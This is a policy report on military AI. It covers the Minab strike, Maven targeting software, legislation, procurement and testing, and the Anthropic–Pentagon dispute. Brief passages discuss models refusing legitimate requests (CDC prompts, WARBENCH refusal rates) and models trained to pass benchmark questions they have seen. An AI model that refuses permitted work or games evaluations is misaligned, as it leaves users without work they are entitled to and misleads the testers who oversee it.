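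Proportionality, the rule behind the collateral damage estimate, forbids civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Software can help with the estimate but cannot replace the commander's judgement.

**Precaution** includes doing "everything feasible" to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if the target turns out to be protected. The wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, though its Law of War Manual contains similar duties.

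AI could change which precautions count as feasible. If a program can search for a school's website in seconds, a staff has a poor excuse for skipping the search, particularly when the building has been on its list for months. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear the opposite effect, that a cursory check may come to seem reasonable if armies get used to striking at very high speed. The central question is whether a force may cite its own chosen pace as a reason for checking less. A commander who sets a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour has a much weaker justification than a crew responding to a missile in flight, which has no choice about the time available.

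Woodcock and Dorsey also cite a former US intelligence analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. He said internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that they fell far behind and their superiors accepted this. The images used for Minab were reportedly more than five years old. If the analyst is right, the military was already failing to meet its own standard before Maven used the record to generate a recommendation.

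### Legal justifications drafted by a language model

The Pentagon has reportedly used AI to help evaluate whether strikes are legal. Woodcock and Dorsey object that developers optimise language models for fluent text, not for legal reasoning or fact-checking. The best models have learned the rules, as their ARMOR 2025 scores indicate, but even good legal reasoning would not have protected the school. Given only the old record, a model could have started from the false premise that the building belonged to a naval base and validly concluded that the strike was lawful, because a naval base is a military objective.

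Asking a model to justify a strike also tends to produce a one-sided answer. A lawyer would learn more by asking for every fact on which the strike's lawfulness depends, with its source and date, and anything that would make the strike unlawful. For Minab, the same model might then have reported that nobody had confirmed in years what the building was used for. That would help the staff with precaution, by showing them what to check, but much less with proportionality.

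A polished draft can also make it look as though somebody deliberated when nobody did. Investigators would need the edit history to see how long the lawyer spent on the draft and what the lawyer changed.

### Who answers for a mistake?

A state is responsible for its forces' violations of the law, including a failure to verify a target, even if nobody meant to harm civilians. Convicting an individual is harder. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. The attack must have been wilfully directed at civilians, or indiscriminate. But gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and Bo considers the failures at Minab so plain that the staff could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

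That is a strong conclusion to draw from preliminary evidence. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction, and an officer who honestly believed that the building was a barracks did not intend to attack a school. Much depends on what each person knew, so an officer who dismissed a warning that the intelligence was old has a weaker defense than one whose screen never displayed the warning.

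Bo expects AI to make such cases harder to investigate, because a system's reasoning may be difficult to reconstruct. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that spreading information across many programs makes it harder to tell who knew what. But a platform can log which record a user opened and when, and that log is better evidence than someone's memory of a phone call. Bo also argues that failing to set up the software to use recent data would breach the duty of precaution. Responsibility could then extend to the people who configured the platform, perhaps months before the strike.

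### The Senate panel's provisions

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write much of the Pentagon's policy into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explain it in more detail. The main provisions would:

- require systems to let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control;
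- require records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target;
- codify the existing review of autonomous weapons and set criteria for testing them;
- create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The panel urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill would also direct the department to prepare for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed". The office that checks whether the systems work faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

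Large parts of the text came from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so it would cover Maven. But it defines "ultimate human responsibility" only for weapon systems, and its design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The testing office would have to certify autonomous weapons that work without human supervision, but not software that recommends targets.

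The most valuable part of Kelly's bill for decision support is the repository. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. Investigators need these rejected targets to calculate an error rate.

The House Armed Services Committee's version was less specific. It included sections on AI incident reporting and on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, but Liang notes that it deferred more to the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) counts more than a dozen AI provisions in the Senate bill.

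On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It includes requirements for autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels and a trial of data-security tools for AI. It authorises about $1.14 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Congress will vote on this text, not the June draft, so the Senate panel's rules are not yet law, and their June wording does not reliably show what will become law.

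### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in a group of government experts in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group was asked to draft elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Its draft text describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. Software like Maven does not fit that description when a person approves each strike, so even if states agreed to a treaty on these lines, it would not cover most decision-support software.

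A separate set of UN talks covers military AI in general, including decision support. These talks are at a much earlier stage, with states exchanging views but not yet negotiating a treaty. In its June 2026 briefing for these talks, Human Rights Watch asked for limits on speed and scale.

### American, NATO, British and Chinese doctrine

The public documents of the main military powers agree that people must remain responsible, but they differ over what those people have to do.

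The US president's memorandum calls for adopting AI deliberately across national security work, within the existing chain of command. Commanders and operators must exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, which may or may not include approving each target.

NATO's documents, as Delaporte summarises them, envisage using AI to understand the battlefield, handle large amounts of data, support decisions and run autonomous systems. The alliance's 2021 strategy requires "clear human responsibility" for AI, but does not specify who must approve a strike. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this wording lets the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances.

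In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described a narrower category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features: such a weapon is lethal, has no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once launched, attacks indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one that could be stopped after launch would fall outside the category even if it had the other four.

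Chinese military writing about Maven, a US system, gives a better idea of what AI is for. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese military's newspaper, 中国军网, describes Maven as combining data from every service, ranking threats and choosing forces to strike them. It credits Maven with cutting the time to strike to minutes in Iran, but warns that jamming, cities and camouflage reduce accuracy and that too much output can overload commanders. It does not discuss who should approve a strike. Because the article is about an American system, it is only indirect evidence of Chinese doctrine.

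Chinese experiments have given AI a larger role in command than the official position on human control might suggest. D'Souza (2025), in *Generative AI and Military Applications*, describes a "Virtual AI Commander" at China's National Defence University. In simulated exercises, tactical commanders could submit plans to it and receive a decision. The exercises do not show that the Chinese military would let software command a real operation.

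### Mission command

Under mission command, a senior officer tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and they work out how. Western armies favour it because the people closest to the fighting often have the best information, and because radio links fail.

Delaporte expects conversational AI to strengthen this approach, because junior officers who can search the same data as headquarters need to ask for instructions less. She cites General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, who combines centralised command with decentralised execution and calls initiative "the ultimate form of discipline".

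The same software could have the opposite effect. A brigade commander with 30 platoons has two minutes an hour for each, and so has to delegate. If a language model summarises all 30 platoons' reports and drafts their orders, that limit largely disappears, and a nervous commander can direct every patrol. Headquarters can also control junior officers less visibly, by deciding which data and options their AI assistant offers. The Chinese virtual commander is the extreme case, in which subordinates bring their plans to a machine for approval.

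Jamming weakens Delaporte's case. Junior leaders most need to act alone when they have lost contact with headquarters, but they would then also lose any model that runs in a distant data centre. A small model on a laptop would still work, but such models often broke legal constraints in the WARBENCH tests. For now, AI probably helps headquarters more, because headquarters has the better connection and the larger models. Commanders can counter this by setting in advance which decisions they will leave to subordinates, even when they can watch every move.

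### Are new rules needed?

The US government has long argued that existing law is enough. The law of armed conflict regulates attacks, whatever tools a staff uses. It already required the military to verify the target at Minab, so a new rule against the same mistake would have been redundant. Detailed rules about software also go out of date quickly. According to Liang, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, which makes the law the main limit on how the military uses them.

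This argument is convincing about what the law forbids, but less so about how anyone would detect a violation. The "everything feasible" standard sets no minimum review time and requires no record of how often reviewers refuse a target. A staff can neglect the duty for years before a strike like Minab exposes the neglect.

Supporters of separate rules for decision support want to fill that gap, and the July 2026 House bill on verifying AI-generated targets would partly do so. According to Just Security, Congress's plans for protecting civilians have important gaps. The Center for American Progress called for robust safeguards in the defence bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Tan (2026) proposes updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

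Decision support is hard to define. A broad definition would include a spreadsheet of weapon ranges, while a narrow one would let a supplier avoid the rules by relabelling its product. A rule covering any software that nominates or ranks targets, with or without AI, would avoid most of these problems. It could require records, tests on outdated data and a measured rate of rejected targets. These requirements would take some time, but very little compared with the months staff spend preparing a list of fixed targets.

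Others would ban some uses outright. Members of both US parties support keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, though the Senate panel did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep it out of nuclear targeting as well. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Opponents answer that a software update can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one, so inspectors could not verify a ban, and states that obeyed it would be at a disadvantage. Kelly's bill avoids part of this dispute by explicitly allowing weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

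The objection about verification is serious for drones, because an army can alter them overnight. It is weaker against a ban on striking people on the basis of a score like Lavender's. Such a ban would also be hard to verify, but an army that obeyed it would lose only a method whose accuracy it can rarely establish.

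## Procurement and testing

A testing requirement achieves little unless someone has the staff, time and access to run the tests. The Pentagon developed its buying and testing procedures around weapons, which change slowly and which it owns once it buys them. A language model changes every few months, remains the property of a company with its own terms of use, and may do one task well and a similar one badly.

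A missile changes little in the first few years after it passes its trials. A language model also stays fixed after installation, but a newer one soon replaces it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that nobody can update Claude like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one with it. Test results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one, which may be better at most tasks and worse at a few.

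Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, in which leading models hallucinated on 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, so the percentages are probably too high for current ones. Performance also differs greatly between tasks, which a single score would not show.

Software also needs an authority to operate, which certifies that it is secure enough for a government network. Kane and Chaudhry say getting one can take 12 to 18 months. If a company releases a model every four months, a model certified after a year is three releases behind when staff first use it.

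The Pentagon now prefers to license software instead of owning it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said a licence lets the supplier keep improving the product. But licensing may leave the buyer with less to inspect. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Army called a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril a "black box" because the Army could not tell whether unauthorised users had access. The Army has apparently reduced that problem since.

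### Maven's move into the permanent budget

Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot, and Maven Smart System grew out of it. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo ordering officials to make the platform a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. CSIS reports that the memo also moved oversight of the platform to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which had shared responsibility for Maven with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

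The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion by May 2025. Toh and Ayoub put planned spending on the platform at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original 2024 budget. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes a combined $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system.

The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number of users doubled about every six months before the Iran war and in about eight months afterwards. Growth has continued since. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a larger licensing arrangement took effect on 1 October.

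These numbers show demand but don't measure accuracy. Many new users may never work on a target, since the Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Stanley said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Each replacement makes the platform more useful and harder to give up. Palantir says its software works with any supplier's language model, so the Pentagon can switch models much more easily than it can replace Palantir.

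The Pentagon justifies the spending largely by its plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. CSIS cites an April 2025 report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the department had no framework to guide that plan and had not set or tracked concrete goals. Without such goals, it is hard to judge whether expanding Maven improves it.

### Spending on models, platforms and drones

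The published figures cover different periods and kinds of product, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Purchase | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement for language models | Up to $200 million | Two years from July 2025 |
| Maven Smart System | Nearly $1.3 billion | Through 2029 |
| Palantir's Army contract for data and AI tools | Up to $10 billion | Awarded in 2025 |
| Air Force drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft | $8.9 billion | 2025 to 2029 |
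| All "autonomy and autonomous systems" | $13.4 billion requested | 2026 |

The Anthropic agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while the Air Force's drone programme averages about $1.8 billion. OpenAI, Google and xAI also received agreements in July 2025, and if their ceilings matched Anthropic's, all four agreements would cost at most $400 million a year.

Language models look cheap partly because their makers spread development costs over millions of commercial customers. The drone figures also include airframes and engines, and the $13.4 billion covers remotely operated drones as well as autonomous ones. The cost of the computers that run language models appears elsewhere. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told Harper that secure computing was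 one of the department's biggest challenges, because it cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The department has asked Congress to fund its own data centres under its AI Arsenal programme.

In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The work did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army later transferred the contract to Anduril. Toh and Ayoub cite that contract as an example in their estimate that AI-related programmes could cost more than $75 billion. Because the contract's value is a ceiling, their total includes some money that the Pentagon may never spend.

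NATO bought its own version of Maven Smart System in 2025 for its operational headquarters and did not publish the price. CSIS also lists NATO allies among the users of the American platform. Stanley told Defense One that the Pentagon was advising Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few other allies, which often lack its resources and experience. Allies that buy the American platform can share targets and plans more easily, but they also depend on the same supplier and may share the same errors.

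Chinese purchases are harder to compare because the military posts only some tenders and contract awards, leaving out secret purchases, and China publishes no total for military AI spending. A count of public notices would show what the military is interested in, but not how much it spends or whether the products work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass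 surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

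Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued mainly that the government, not a company, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

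On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

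A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) covers the early rulings, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) covers the later ones.

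| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | The judges refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin struck down the designation under the first law, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' business |
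| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | The judges upheld the designation under the second law, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

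In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. He took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making an operation fail. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

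This evidence gives little support to the fear of a remote shutdown, but a model can also fail during an operation by refusing a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Other suppliers' models refuse requests too, and in the WARBENCH tests GPT-5.4 Pro did so more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used commercial versions, and models for military users may refuse less. Since the risk is shared across suppliers, it is a good reason to test every model for refusals and gives little reason to single out one company.

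The Pentagon also had a good reason not to depend on a supplier whose terms it disliked. Lin agreed that it was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond that. Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract. The company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

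Unless a higher court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but it cannot forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

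### Eight suppliers, and the models in Maven

On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some make language models, while others are known mainly for chips or cloud computing. Michael told reporters that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again.

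Replacing Claude still took about seven months, which is longer than many models remain their makers' newest. A memo of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete.

If the department kept to that schedule, Maven no longer runs Claude. The clearest evidence about what replaced Claude is Stanley's sworn statement in June that Project Maven was using Grok, a model from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI and Google also have agreements for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which companies' models would be used in Maven.

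GenAI.mil is separate from Maven, so its list of models does not show which models Maven uses. The Pentagon says that 1.5 million of its staff were using commercial AI tools in June, up from 80,000 in December 2025. Maven had about 100,000 users, so more than nine in ten of those staff were using other tools.

More suppliers make the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them but create more work for testers. If four suppliers each released a new model every four months, the Pentagon would have 12 models a year to evaluate.

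### The 30-day rule and the test office

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, repeated the deadline. It also directed the department to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology.

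Kane and Chaudhry explain that the memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that it orders standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts. But it does not fund this work or name an office to do it.

Two Pentagon offices could do this testing, but both have lost staff. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half within seven days. It has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The smaller Responsible AI Office began writing clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost people to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work.

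In its defence act for 2026, Congress authorised a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate it and a committee to oversee it. By August the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

In November the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as it had done under the old name.

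The Pentagon tests models before it uses them. According to Lin's order, the department and cloud companies run security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. Kane and Chaudhry, however, say that the department relies on suppliers' own benchmarks and lacks the capacity to evaluate models independently at the scale it needs. Both accounts can be true, since the department might run a few sound evaluations and still be unable to keep up with eight suppliers. The evaluation results, which would help settle the matter, are not public.

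### Field first, or test first?

Supporters of a field-first approach argue that waiting is also dangerous. "The way we've always done it is the most risky course of action," Stanley told Defense One. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames regulation and bureaucracy for weakening the West's ability to deter China, though his company profits from faster buying.

The best evidence for fielding military AI early is that users find faults and uses that a laboratory would miss, as happened with Project Maven's first algorithms and later with its detectors in Ukraine. A long test might also finish after the enemy has changed its camouflage or the supplier has replaced the model.

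This works when users can see mistakes and correct them easily. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. If the draft contains a false figure, an official who knows the subject can fix it. But staff may discover a wrong target only after the strike, or never. After the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon improved Maven's checks on old records, but it could have tested for that weakness beforehand.

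Supporters of testing first also argue that tests speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry point out that operators avoid tools they do not trust, and that a commander has more reason to trust a tool with a known error rate. They would give software provisional security approval quickly but test separately whether it does its job. They oppose using a model in a targeting cell before it has been compared with human analysts.

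Independent tests could be quick. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model's error rate on one task is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 cases without an error. At half an hour per case, checking the answers takes 150 hours, or one week for a team of five. That fits within 30 days only if the cases, the correct answers, the secure computers and the testers are ready when the model arrives. A security clearance alone takes most of a year. Imposing the 30-day rule while cutting the staff who would have to meet it is therefore a bigger problem than the rule itself.

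A sensible compromise is to test a model more thoroughly for uses where a mistake could do more harm. Staff could start drafting supply reports with a new model within days, but keep using the older, tested model for targeting until the new one had passed its tests. This would require running both models for a few weeks, with controls to keep staff from using the new one for targeting.

### What an acceptance test should measure

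Buyers use an acceptance test to decide whether to take a product into service. For an AI system, the test has to imitate the task and include the conditions in which that kind of system tends to fail.

| Kind of AI | What to measure | Conditions to include |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Precision and recall for each type of object, and analysts' results on the same images | Snow, camouflage, new regions and unfamiliar sensors |
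| Scoring models | Share of flagged cases that independent evidence confirms | People and places absent from the training data |
| Planning algorithms | Share of plans that experts accept without knowing who wrote them, and the time needed to check them | Missing weather data and rules that change midway |
| Language models | Invented facts, misstated sources, omissions and refusals | Contradictory reports, old records and planted instructions |
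| Autonomous weapons | Attacks on wrong objects, and breaches of the limits on area and time | Jamming, decoys and a lost radio link |

A detector's average accuracy can hide poor performance in particular conditions. According to the Brennan Center, Maven's algorithms in 2024 correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent of the time in snow. If a tenth of the test images showed snow and the rest showed good weather, the overall score would be 57 percent, and a buyer might never notice how poorly the detector worked in snow. The contract should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each condition, and commanders should not use the detector in conditions where it scores below that minimum.

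A new version of a language model can score higher on average but do worse on an important task. Suppose the old model scores 90 percent on summaries, 85 percent on translation and 85 percent on spotting outdated records, and the new one scores 98, 97 and 70. The average rises from 87 to 88 percent, but the new model misses twice as many outdated records. Testers should repeat the whole test for every version and reject any that does seriously worse on a task that affects targeting. They should also keep the questions secret, since a supplier that has seen them can train its model to pass.

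Tests of a decision-support system need to include the people who use it, because they have to catch its mistakes. Testers could put 50 known false targets among 1,000 and have an ordinary staff work through them at wartime speed. If the staff approved 20 of the 50, the system would have failed, even if the software had met every requirement in its contract. The remedy might be a different display or more reviewers instead of a better model. Autonomous weapons need to be tested with the operator's link cut, because operators may be unable to correct them in use.

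Models that score people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group are the hardest to test for acceptance, because testers can rarely establish who is a member. They could check a sample of flagged people against evidence the model never received, such as captured membership lists, but these exist only for some groups and may be wrong. Without such evidence, nobody can measure the model's precision, and a buyer has no grounds for accepting the supplier's figure.
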